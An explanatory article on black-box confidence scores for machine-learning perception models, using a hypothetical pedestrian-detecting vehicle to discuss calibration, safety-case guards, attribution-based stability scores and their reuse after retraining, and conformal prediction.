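# Black-box confidence estimation for machine-learning models: reuse across sensors and model updates

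## Confidence scores, black boxes and safety cases

Black-box confidence estimation is a family of techniques for judging how far to rely on a single prediction of a machine-learning model, using only the model's inputs and outputs. The result is usually a number called a confidence score. Engineers want these scores because a model that is accurate on average still makes mistakes, and a system that can identify a doubtful prediction can do something cautious instead of acting on it. Because these techniques do not use the model's inner workings, an engineer can in principle apply the same one to a camera, lidar or radar model, and apply it again after each retraining. Researchers and safety engineers disagree about how much of the method, and of the evidence behind it, still applies after a change of sensor or a retraining.

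A hypothetical vehicle drives on town streets, using a neural network to find pedestrians in the images from its front camera. For each pedestrian, the network outputs a box around the person and a score between 0 and 1. A separate check, called the guard, slows the vehicle when the score falls below a threshold. The manufacturer retrains the network every month on new images. A year later, it offers a version of the vehicle with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and a second network that finds pedestrians in the lidar data.

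Confidence scores matter for safety because the consequences of an error can depend on the confidence attached to it. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a static object. The mistake can end in a collision if the network's confidence is high, but low confidence can trigger a fallback that avoids the collision.

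### Three meanings of "confidence"

A confidence score belongs to one prediction: 0.9 for this box in this frame. It need not be a probability.

A statistical confidence level applies to an estimate made from a sample, not to any individual prediction. Suppose the detector finds all 300 pedestrians in a random test sample. If its true miss rate were 1% or more, it would find all 300 less than 5% of the time, so the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

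Assurance confidence is the strength with which evidence supports a claim in a safety case. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses an ISO standard's definition of assurance, "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". According to the paper, this confidence depends not only on statistical confidence in the evidence but also on the validity of the evidence and the soundness of the reasoning built on it. If all 300 pedestrians walked past in sunshine, the 95% is still calculated correctly, but a reviewer has good reason to doubt a claim about winter evenings.

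The meanings of "confidence" are easy to mix up. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* at the consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. One claim they give as plausible for current sensors is that a traffic light detector correctly identifies 95% of the lights in the city of Vitoria "with confidence 60%". Read alone, the phrase could refer to a statistical confidence level or a threshold on the detector's score, which are very different claims.

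### Calibrated scores

A score is calibrated when it matches observed frequency. If the detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.9 and about 900 of them contain pedestrians, the score is calibrated at that value. If only 700 do, it is overconfident.

The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of language models working with incomplete clinical information, computes it by sorting predictions into ten equal-width bins of confidence and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The error is the average gap, weighted by the share of predictions in the bin:

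ECE = Σ (bin size ÷ total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 600 boxes score 0.9 and 480 of them (80%) are right, while 400 score 0.6 and 260 of them (65%) are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the boxes gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Calibration is a property of averages, which limits its use for a guard. Of the 1,000 boxes that score 0.9, the detector could be right on 760 of 800 by day (95%) and 140 of 200 by night (70%), and the score would still be calibrated because 900 are right in total. A detector that is right nine times in ten could also give every box 0.9, and its score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for separating good boxes from bad.

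Confidence scores are harder to interpret for object detectors because a predicted box can be partly right. In YOLO, a widely used detector, the score is meant to equal the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a score of 50% could mean an even chance of an object in a perfectly placed box, or a certain object in a badly placed one. The difference matters when a vehicle has to decide whether to brake.

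### Degrees of access to the model

Confidence methods differ in how much of the model they need to see. For the pedestrian detector the possibilities are roughly these:

- the answer only, meaning the boxes and their labels;
- output scores, such as the number attached to each box or a score for every class;
- gradients, which measure how much an output would shift if one pixel changed slightly;
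- internal activations, the intermediate values inside the network as it processes an image;
- training data, the images and labels from which the network learned.

Authors agree that a method using only a model's answer is black-box, but disagree about methods that use more information. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, counts even the probabilities behind each output word as white-box information. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes a grey zone between black-box and white-box access, and a separate category, "outside-the-box", for information about how developers built and deployed the system. *SoK* (2022), which covers attacks that extract private information from models, allows a black-box query to return a confidence for every label.

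| What the method sees | *The Origins of Stochasticity* | *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* | *SoK* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | black | black | black |
| Output scores | white | grey | black |
| Gradients | white | white | white |
| Internal activations | white | grey or white | white |
| Training data | not classified | outside the box | grey, for similar data |

There is also no agreement on whether access to training data counts as black-box or white-box. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) includes the full training set in white-box access. The same technique can be black-box or white-box depending on how it is implemented. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that asking a language model to judge its own answer is black-box if one reads the reply and white-box if one reads the probability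 of the word "True".

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in purpose. Security researchers ask what an attacker can get through an interface, and auditors ask what a company must hand over. An engineer who wants to reuse a method asks whether it depends on how the model works inside. For the engineer, a black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including any score the model returns. Even if a model update leaves the interface unchanged, a score of 0.8 may correspond to a different error rate than before. Attribution-based confidence, the share of altered copies of an input on which the model's answer stays the same, is one borderline case. Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as treating the model as a black box, but Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), use gradients to choose which features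 to alter.

### The monitor and its guards

A confidence score improves safety only if another part of the system acts on it. Bloomfield and colleagues place the machine-learning sensor inside a monitor architecture adapted from a standard for unmanned aircraft. The sensor does the difficult work, guards check for problems, and a recovery function takes over when a guard detects one. Engineers then need less trust in the network, provided they can describe a region of operation that is safe and useful, detect when the vehicle is leaving it, and respond in time.

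The templates use guards of three types:

- An environment guard checks the conditions around the model. Some differences are gross, and a photocell can detect that it is too dark. Others are subtle, such as scenes unlike the training images, and may take several measurements to detect.
- A health guard checks the state of the model itself. It might look at patterns of activation, at computing load, or at whether small changes to the input flip the prediction.
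- A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against known limits. A pedestrian who appears to cross 30 metres between two frames would trip one.

The slow-down check in the example is closest to a health guard and should not be relied on for the other jobs. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a score based on similarity to the training data may be a poor guide to the model's health, and vice versa. Possible recovery actions are a course correction, reduced speed, a temporary halt or a return to the starting point. The templates implement recovery in conventional software and also exclude machine learning from the guards, because the guards need more assurance than the sensor they check.

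The architecture has known weaknesses. Low sun can blind the camera and cause errors in a guard that relies on the same image. An unstable prediction can stay within every limit the guards enforce. A guard that triggers too easily makes the vehicle stop and start in traffic, which is also dangerous. The templates also list the possibility that the monitor goes out of date as sensors adapt or degrade, and monthly retraining raises the same possibility with each update.

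### Choosing a threshold

Henne and colleagues devised two measures for a system with a fallback of this kind. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong with a score above the threshold. The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all inputs that it gets right with a score above the threshold. Roughly, a low remaining error rate makes the system safe and a high remaining accuracy rate makes it useful.

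In a hypothetical test of 1,000 inputs, the model gets 920 right and 80 wrong. With the threshold at 0.8, 850 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones score above it, so the remaining error rate is 2% and the remaining accuracy rate is 85%. The vehicle slows on the other 130 inputs, 70 of them needlessly. Raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves 700 right and 5 wrong answers above it. The remaining error rate falls to 0.5% and the remaining accuracy rate to 70%, and the vehicle slows on 295 inputs.

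Other summaries can hide this trade-off. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) sorts predictions into the same four groups, and one of its metrics adds the accurate and certain predictions to the inaccurate and uncertain ones. In the example, raising the threshold lowers that total from 91% to 77.5%, even though it reduces dangerous errors by three quarters.

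Henne and colleagues measured this trade-off on real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accepting a remaining accuracy of 75% could cut remaining error from almost 12% to 2%. German traffic signs were easier, and Bloomfield and colleagues concluded from the same results that some methods kept remaining accuracy above 80% with remaining error below 0.1%. Both tests used image classifiers, which give an answer for every input. A pedestrian detector can also draw no box, and then the guard has no score to compare.

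The experiments also show why a threshold that suits one confidence method may not suit another. Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, gave scores close to the observed frequency of right answers. Learned confidence, which trains the network to output its own score, gave much lower scores. Both methods separated right answers from wrong ones well, but at different thresholds, such as 0.9 for the ensembles and 0.7 for learned confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a requirement should limit the two rates without fixing the threshold, and that engineers must find a suitable threshold each time they train or retrain a model.

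### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and colleagues build their safety cases from a few kinds of element.

A claim in a safety case asserts a property of the system or part of it. "The vehicle is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writers break it down into narrower claims that can be tested directly against evidence. One such claim might be that the detector's remaining error rate is at most 2% on town streets in daylight. Town streets and daylight are part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

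An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the larger claim. Here it has to justify applying results from 1,000 test images to the streets where the vehicle will drive, and much of the difficulty is in doing so.

In a safety case, evidence is factual material such as a test report. The case must state what the evidence shows and why it can be trusted, for example because someone checked the labels and the tested network was the one in the vehicle. A report on one version of the network does not by itself support a claim about an updated version.

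An assumption is a claim that a safety case includes without justification, for example that next month's images will resemble this month's. Writing it down lets a reviewer challenge it.

A defeater is a stated reason for doubt. Some defeaters, such as a trial with 4% confident errors, rebut a claim by giving grounds to believe the opposite. Others, such as a lack of testing in rain, undercut the support for it. Safety-case writers can respond with more evidence, a narrower claim, a different argument or a simpler design. Quantifying the remaining doubt is harder. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and often settle for a qualitative judgement such as "adequate".

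### Where the positions divide

The most optimistic position is that the score and its threshold both remain valid when the model changes. Bloomfield and colleagues come close to this position when they write that attribution-based confidence needs no additional testing or calibration after retraining. Elsewhere in the same report, they acknowledge that evidence may still be needed to validate the score, and their advice on thresholds conflicts with the optimistic position.

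A more cautious approach is to reuse only the method and refit it for each new model on fresh labelled examples. Two such methods are conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers, and uncertainty wrappers, which bound the chance of error in the current situation.

Others think too little survives to rely on, and would estimate confidence from the model's internals instead. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* acknowledges that black-box methods are widely applicable but finds that they have limited access to the most informative signals. That finding is about language models and may not hold for camera-based models.

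Much of the disagreement is about what a score means. If 0.8 is an observed frequency of correct answers, someone has to measure it again for each model. If it is the share of altered images on which the answer stayed the same, the definition can stay fixed, but someone still has to show that the score is related to actual errors. When a new sensor produces a cloud of laser returns instead of a grid of pixels, someone also has to decide what counts as a small alteration. After a model update the sensor is the same, and the main question is whether retraining has changed the errors so that the old threshold no longer catches them.

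Verifying a low miss rate also takes a lot of data. If the manufacturer draws a fresh random sample of 300 pedestrians each month and finds no misses, it can claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To claim a rate below 0.01% with the same confidence, it would need about 30,000 pedestrians with no misses, all collected before the next update.

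## The case for keeping one stability score across model updates

If no part of a confidence score is fitted to a particular model, the score doesn't need refitting when the model changes. Bloomfield and colleagues make this case for attribution-based confidence, which alters an input many times and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. They argue that the scores are probabilities, so engineers can compare them between models, and that the method needs no new calibration or testing after retraining.

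A stability score is the share of answers that stay unchanged, so 80 unchanged answers out of 100 is 0.8 for any network, with no training penalty to adjust. Learned confidence, where the network outputs its own score, does depend on such a penalty, which developers apply to low scores so that the network does not give a low score to everything. Changing the penalty rescales all the scores, so 0.7 from the January network and 0.7 from the February network can mean different things. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore expect that every change will require extensive testing to find a new threshold.

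Jha and colleagues designed the score for people who have a trained model but no training or validation data, perhaps for privacy or security reasons. A vehicle manufacturer that buys its pedestrian detector from a supplier could be in that position. A manufacturer that trains its own detector would still save the cost of labelling new images every month.

### How the score works

Jha and colleagues measure stability by changing parts of the input and checking whether the model's answer changes. They concentrate the changes on the features that contributed most to the answer. A feature's contribution is called its attribution. Changing random pixels would be simpler, but most of the changes would be wasted because an image has many pixels and most have little effect on the answer.

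They calculate attributions mainly with integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The calculation starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and fades in the real image. At each step it finds the gradient for every pixel. A pixel's attribution is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the difference between its real and baseline values:

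A_j(x) = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα

Here F is the model's output for the predicted class, x is the real input, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice a sum replaces the integral, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the exact value.

With a baseline of zero, the algorithm then has four steps:

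1. Run the model on the input, record its answer and calculate the attribution of each feature.
2. Divide each attribution by the feature's value, ignore the sign, and scale the results to add up to 1. This gives each feature a sampling probability, P(x_j) = |A_j/x_j| ÷ Σ|A_k/x_k|.
3. Make a number of altered copies of the input, resetting features to the baseline with these probabilities.
4. Run the model on the copies and report the share that give the original answer.

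Suppose an input has three features with values (2, 1, 4) and attributions (1.2, 0.6, 0.4). Dividing each attribution by its feature's value gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3, so the sampling probabilities are about 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. If the model gives its original answer on 83 of 100 altered copies, the score is 0.83. The score comes from a sample, so it has a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100), or about 0.04. If the threshold is 0.8, another 100 copies of the same input could easily give a score below it. Halving the standard error would take 400 copies.

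The algorithm does not specify how much of the input to alter. Its sampling probabilities add up to 1, so if it is followed literally, each copy has one feature reset on average. That is a big change to an input with three features and a tiny one to an image with 50,000 pixels. Jha and colleagues illustrate the idea with much larger changes. Their photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, keeps its label when they mask the 0.2% or 4% of the image with the highest attributions. When they add a printed patch designed to make the network label the image "banana", many of the altered copies go back to "yawl". An engineer has to choose how much to reset and use the same amount for every model version, because otherwise the versions' scores are not comparable even as measures of stability.

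### The assumptions behind the sampling

Jha and colleagues justify the sampling probabilities with a theorem that, close to the input, the sensitivity of the output to feature j is approximately A_j/x_j. The proof assumes that attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the outputs on the real input and on the baseline. It also assumes that the linear part of each attribution dominates.

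The theorem is exact for a linear model. If the output is 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.1x₃, the input (2, 1, 4) has the attributions in the example above, and dividing each attribution by its feature value recovers the weights 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1.

For a nonlinear function such as a neural network, the derivative of an attribution has two terms. One is A_j/x_j, and the other depends on the second derivative, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. Jha and colleagues drop the second term in their proof. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper doubted that this was justified, because integrated gradients were designed to give credit to features whose local gradient is zero. Suppose an output rises in step with a pixel's brightness up to 1 and then stays flat. At brightness 2, the true sensitivity is 0, but the attribution is 1 and the theorem gives a sensitivity of 0.5.

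The same reviewer thought the method didn't need the theorem, since most people would accept that resetting an unimportant feature rarely changes the answer. That seems right. Poor attributions affect which features the algorithm resets, but the final score is still a count of the model's actual answers.

The error matters more for the claim that the score is conservative. The algorithm targets the most influential features, so the score should be lower than if the algorithm reset every feature with equal probability. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound in this sense, provided someone justifies the accuracy of the attributions. Attributions depend on the network, so a safety case that relies on the lower bound would have to justify their accuracy again after retraining, which weakens the claim that no new testing is needed.

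### The experiments of 2019

Jha and colleagues first tested the score on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When they rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, accuracy and confidence fell together. They also gave the digit network pictures of clothing and of letters in unusual fonts, for which no digit could be the right answer. About 70% of the ordinary digits scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of the clothing and 26% of the letters.

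In these results, the score responds to unfamiliar inputs, but it would be unreliable for screening them out. At a threshold of 0.85, it would reject 30% of ordinary digits and accept almost 20% of pictures of clothing.

Other experiments used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a network. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Jha and colleagues used four standard algorithms that make small changes across the whole image (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner). They also added visible patches to 1,000 of the photographs, using either a banana or toaster patch with a size of 25% or a baseball patch of 50 by 50 pixels. Most of the patched images got low scores. This fits the method, because a patch concentrates the attribution in a small area, and resetting part of that area can break the attack.

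The reviewers liked the idea but found the evidence weak. One asked how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones, and how much accuracy would improve if the model abstained on its least confident answers. The published paper mostly shows curves of how many inputs fall below each score, which measure neither. The same reviewer was not convinced that the method beat Platt scaling, which uses held-out examples to convert a model's raw outputs into probabilities, and pointed out that most developers have held-out examples. Another reviewer doubted that attributions on ImageNet photographs are concentrated enough for the sampling to help much. Jha and colleagues do plot attributions strongly concentrated in a few features, so this objection may apply to some images more than others.

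The same confidence score can need different thresholds for different networks. In *Detecting Deepfake Videos using Attribution-Based Confidence Metric*, Fernandes, Raj and colleagues (2020) used the score to recognise videos in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. They trained a face-recognition network on real videos only and did not fit a calibration model, but they still needed a threshold. They chose 0.94 because real videos scored above it. That threshold would have rejected at least 30% of ordinary inputs on the digits used by Jha and colleagues, who calculated the score in the same way, so a score of 0.9 that was suspicious for the face-recognition network was unremarkable for theirs.

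### Stable answers can be wrong

The share of unchanged answers is a probability, as Bloomfield and colleagues say, but it is the probability that an answer stays the same under certain alterations. A guard requires the probability that the answer is right.

A hypothetical, simplified pedestrian detector answers either "pedestrian" or "clear road". In 1,000 frames, 50 of which contain a pedestrian, a badly retrained version answers "clear road" 990 times and finds only 10 of the pedestrians. Almost nothing changes a "clear road" answer, so these answers score 0.99. The 40 wrong ones all pass a threshold of 0.8, so the guard never slows the vehicle for the missed pedestrians. The error rate among answers that pass is 4%. The score's definition has not changed, and it still correctly measures stability.

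Some evidence suggests that stable predictions are more likely to be correct. *APEX* (2026) found that on the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-100, predictions stayed the same under noise more often for regular examples than for examples a network has to memorise. Regular examples are usually easier to classify. But the result describes averages over groups of examples, and a network can also be stable because it has learned to ignore a class.

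Kalita and Singh (2026) produced this failure in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*. They made six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slight changes in brightness and contrast, a little noise, a little blur, and JPEG compression. Their label stability is the share of these changes that leave the predicted label unchanged. It does not use attributions, so their study tests a method closely related to attribution-based confidence, not that method itself.

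In one experiment they removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the training data for CIFAR-10. The resulting network recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but its answers on those images were almost as stable as before. Other comparisons in the study have the same pattern:

| Network | Right answers | Label stability |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all bird and cat pictures | 77% of birds and cats | 0.87 |
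| Trained on 2% of bird and cat pictures | 9% of birds and cats | 0.82 |
| Final layer fully trained | 92% of images | 0.94 |
| Final layer stopped after 50 training steps | 79% of images | 0.91 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs | 86% of images | 0.91 |
| ResNet-18 on retinal scans | 63% of images | 0.91 |

The birds and cats are the closest match to monthly retraining. If one month's training images contain few pedestrians at night, the new detector could become much worse at finding them while its stability scores hardly change. An engineer who relied on the old threshold would get no warning. Kalita and Singh traced part of the problem in the retinal scans to the same cause. One frozen network with a newly trained final layer found only 12% of cases of drusen (deposits under the retina), which were rare in the training data, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as any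 others.

Their results also weaken the claim that scores are comparable between models. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks averaged 0.91 to 0.94 on an overall consistency score that combines label stability with changes in confidence. Transformers, a newer type of network, averaged 0.95 to 0.96. They were also more accurate, so some of the difference is probably real, but Kalita and Singh advise against comparing the values across architectures without qualification.

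Some researchers add a step that converts stability into a probability that the answer is correct. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) disturbs a language model's internal states, measures the effect, and uses a classifier for the conversion. This step gives the score a fitted part again, so the original reason for not recalibrating it no longer applies.

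### Comparison with the model's own confidence

Stability could still be useful for ranking predictions even if it is not the probability of being right. The natural comparison is with softmax confidence, the highest class probability in the model's output, which requires no extra computation. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared a wide range of confidence scores for image classifiers and found that softmax confidence performed best overall.

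Kalita and Singh found a similar result for stability. They measured AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, softmax confidence reached 0.876 and label stability 0.700. Among predictions with a softmax confidence of at least 0.90, label stability fell to 0.508. A second check is needed most on these predictions, because their high softmax confidence gives a guard no reason to reject them.

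Their explanation starts from the margin, the gap between the model's two highest raw class outputs. An alteration changes the answer only if it moves the outputs far enough to close that gap:

margin ≤ √2 × size of the movement in the outputs

Stability could add information if wrong answers moved further than right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh found almost no such difference, with an AUROC of 0.515 for the size of the movement. On ordinary images, a changed answer is mostly a sign that the margin was small, and the model's output already contains the margin.

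This result may not carry over fully to attribution-based confidence. Six alterations allow only seven values, so many right and wrong answers tie. Using 100 copies aimed at influential features would give a finer score. The combined consistency score did better, at 0.819, but was still below softmax confidence. Strengthening all six changes also made that score worse. Attribution-based confidence might still add something on ordinary images, but the 2019 experiments do not include the comparison that would show it.

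Stability helped when noise or an attack had distorted the model's own confidence. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10, the consistency score scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin. It also separated images altered by a mild adversarial attack from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. This agrees with Jha and colleagues' findings on adversarial examples and is the best evidence for keeping a stability check in a vehicle.

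Even here, the benefit depended on having labelled examples of the noise. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to combine stability with ordinary confidence. Adding stability improved AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when the training data included such examples, but by 0.002 when it contained only other kinds of corruption, such as blur or weather effects.

One NeurIPS reviewer had also warned that an attacker who knew about attribution-based confidence could design images to score highly. Jha and colleagues argued that fooling both a model and its confidence score is harder than fooling the model alone. Kalita and Singh's experiments support both claims. When the attacker put heavy weight on stability, the detection AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.09, well below guessing, but the share of attacks that changed the model's answer also fell, from 98% to 6%. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack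 of this type, and a better one might not have the same trade-off.

### Attributions without gradients

A supplier who provides the detector through an interface would not normally expose the gradients that the original method needs. However, Jha and colleagues' algorithm can use attributions from any source, and attributions can be estimated from queries alone.

*Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) estimates a gradient by moving the input a small distance in a random direction, measuring how much the output changes, and averaging over many directions. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) uses queries to produce attributions that resemble gradient-based ones and are meant to satisfy completeness. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses Sobol indices, which measure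 how much of the variation in the output comes from each part of the input. These indices divide up the variance rather than the output itself, so an engineer could not assume that they satisfy completeness.

A query-only version therefore looks possible, but it would be slow. With 50 steps from the baseline to the image and 100 random directions at each step, it would need about 5,000 runs of the network for one image, before making any altered copies, and 100 directions is very few for 50,000 pixels. The gradient-based version with the same number of steps and 100 altered copies needs roughly 150 runs. Either is a heavy load for a vehicle that has to react within a fraction of a second.

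The interface would also have to return a number for each class rather than only a label. Bloomfield and colleagues note that attribution-based confidence needs numerical outputs that change smoothly with the input. The method was designed for classifiers, so anyone applying it to a detector that draws boxes has to decide whether a box that shifts by ten pixels counts as the same answer.

Replacing the attribution method also changes the score. When Jha and colleagues compared methods on clothing and letters, DeepSHAP, which also divides credit among features, did slightly better than integrated gradients, and plain gradients did worse. Evidence from the gradient-based version may therefore not apply to a query-based one, even for the same network.

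### Baselines and unfamiliar inputs

The baseline affects both the attributions and the altered copies, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* describes the choice of baseline as an open question. Jha and colleagues use zero for simplicity, which is black in an image. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that black pixels then always have zero attribution, because they already equal the baseline. For a pedestrian in a dark coat at night, the algorithm would ignore many of the pixels that matter most, and resetting them to black would change nothing. The reviewer suggested averaging over several baselines.

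A black baseline can also favour one output. If the detector outputs "clear road" for a black image, blacking out parts of a scene will tend to push it towards "clear road". A correct "pedestrian" output may then score as unstable, and a missed pedestrian as stable. Retraining could change the detector's output for the black image, which would change a scene's score for reasons unrelated to how well it detects pedestrians.

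Unfamiliar inputs raise a similar problem. An image of a fallen tree or an overturned lorry may be unlike any of the training images, yet the network may still give the same answer to it and to all nearby inputs. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this, and also mention unfamiliar inputs that get the same answer as the baseline. They reply that attribution-based confidence should serve only as a health guard, alongside a separate environment guard.

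That reply covers the fallen tree if the environment guard works. It is less effective for the birds and cats in Kalita and Singh's experiment, which were ordinary test pictures of classes the network had learned badly. Similarly, if a detector steadily reported "clear road" on a normal street with a pedestrian in it, a guard that looks for unusual scenes could reasonably pass the scene, and a health guard based on stability would pass the detector's output.

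### A guarantee about stability alone

Keeping the score is easier to justify if the only claim in the safety case is that an answer is stable. Even after retraining, the guard can measure stability afresh on every input without labels, but each measurement requires many runs of the model.

Kalita and Singh propose an alternative that needs less computation and gives a guarantee about stability. They run 1,000 unlabelled images and their altered copies through the model, record how far the outputs move, and use the results to set a minimum margin. The model then runs once on each new image, and an image whose margin exceeds the minimum receives a certificate that its answer will not change. The method limits the share of images that receive a certificate but whose answer would still change. With the limit set at 5%, the highest share in 84 test runs was 0.3%.

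The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the ones used to set the minimum margin, which depends on how far a particular model's outputs move. At the 5% limit, the method used with transformers certified 63.5% of images in STL-10, a set of larger photographs, but with convolutional networks it certified only 1.2% of images in CIFAR-10. A manufacturer using this method would have to set the minimum again after each monthly update, but could use unlabelled images from its vehicles.

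## The case for keeping the method and recalibrating it each time

With labelled images, a manufacturer can make claims about whether a model's answers are correct, as well as whether they are stable. But people have to label new images whenever the model changes. Supporters of this approach point out that the procedure and its proof stay the same for a camera network, a lidar network or next month's version of either, but engineers have to refit the threshold whenever the model, the sensor or the conditions change.

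Conformal prediction and uncertainty wrappers both follow this pattern. Conformal prediction produces sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen average rate, while a wrapper keeps the model's single answer and bounds the chance that it is wrong.

### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, holds out a calibration set from training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a way to turn any model's rough measure of uncertainty into one with a guarantee.

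Suppose a simplified detector chooses between "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "clear road" for each frame, and its outputs for the three answers add up to 1. The engineers want sets that contain the true answer at least 95% of the time, so the permitted miss rate, α, is 0.05. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which is high when an answer fits badly with the model's output. A common choice is 1 minus the output for that answer.
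2. Collect n labelled frames for calibration and calculate the score of the true answer in each.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For each new frame, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 500 calibration frames, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 501 × 0.95 = 475.95, so the threshold is the 476th score. If that score is 0.82, the set includes every answer with an output of at least 0.18. A new frame with outputs of 0.70 for "pedestrian", 0.22 for "cyclist" and 0.08 for "clear road" gets a set containing "pedestrian" and "cyclist". After retraining, the 476th score might be 0.65. The minimum output would then be 0.35, and the same three outputs would give a set containing only "pedestrian".

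A guard could slow the vehicle whenever the set does not contain exactly one answer. If a single answer is wrong, the true answer is outside the set. Such misses average at most 5% of frames, so wrong single answers can't be more common than that. The error rate among the answers the vehicle acts on can be higher. If only half the frames get a single answer and all the misses are among them, one in ten of those answers is wrong.

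The same steps work for numerical predictions. For a lidar network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian, the score can be the gap between the estimated and true distances. If the 476th gap is 0.4 metres, the method returns the estimate plus or minus 0.4 metres. The method can also start from a stability score, since Angelopoulos and Bates list a model's response to small random input changes among the usable measures. Attribution-based confidence, used this way, would need labelled examples after each update, like any other score.

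### Why the form of the model does not matter

The proof uses only the order of the scores. The true answer has a score in each of the 500 calibration frames and in one new frame, which makes 501 scores. If the frames are exchangeable, the new frame's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The set contains the true answer when that score is among the lowest 476, which has a probability of 476 ÷ 501, or 95.01%.

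In general, if no two scores are equal, the coverage is exactly:

coverage = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties can only raise the coverage. The calculation also explains why the rank is not simply 95% of 500, or 475. Rank 475 would give a coverage of 475 ÷ 501, or 94.8%, which is slightly too low.

The network affects this argument only by producing the scores. Any rule that turns a frame and a possible answer into a number would work, provided the engineers settle on it before they look at the calibration set. The guarantee therefore holds for a convolutional network, a transformer or a network with random weights. A poor network produces larger sets, however. If its outputs contain no information about the frame, many sets will contain several answers and the vehicle will keep slowing down.

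The guarantee depends on fixing the rule in advance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of an analyst who calibrates two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set. The guarantee no longer applies, because the analyst used the calibration examples to choose the model. A manufacturer that trains several candidate networks each month would need data separate from the calibration set to choose between them.

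The calibration set must also contain at least 19 examples for a 95% target. With 18, the method would need a 19th score, which does not exist, so it returns every possible answer.

### Luck in the choice of calibration set

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but they have only one. If it contains unusually easy frames, the threshold will be too strict and the prediction sets will miss the true answer too often. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the usual guarantee for this reason, although people often cite that guarantee to justify the method.

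Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives the exact distribution of the coverage that results from a single calibration set. If the examples are independent and there are no ties, the coverage follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 500 calibration frames and a 95% target, the parameters are 476 and 25, so the average coverage is 95.0% and the standard deviation is about one percentage point. Nine calibration sets in ten would give coverage between about 93.3% and 96.5%, and 47% of all sets would give less than 95%.

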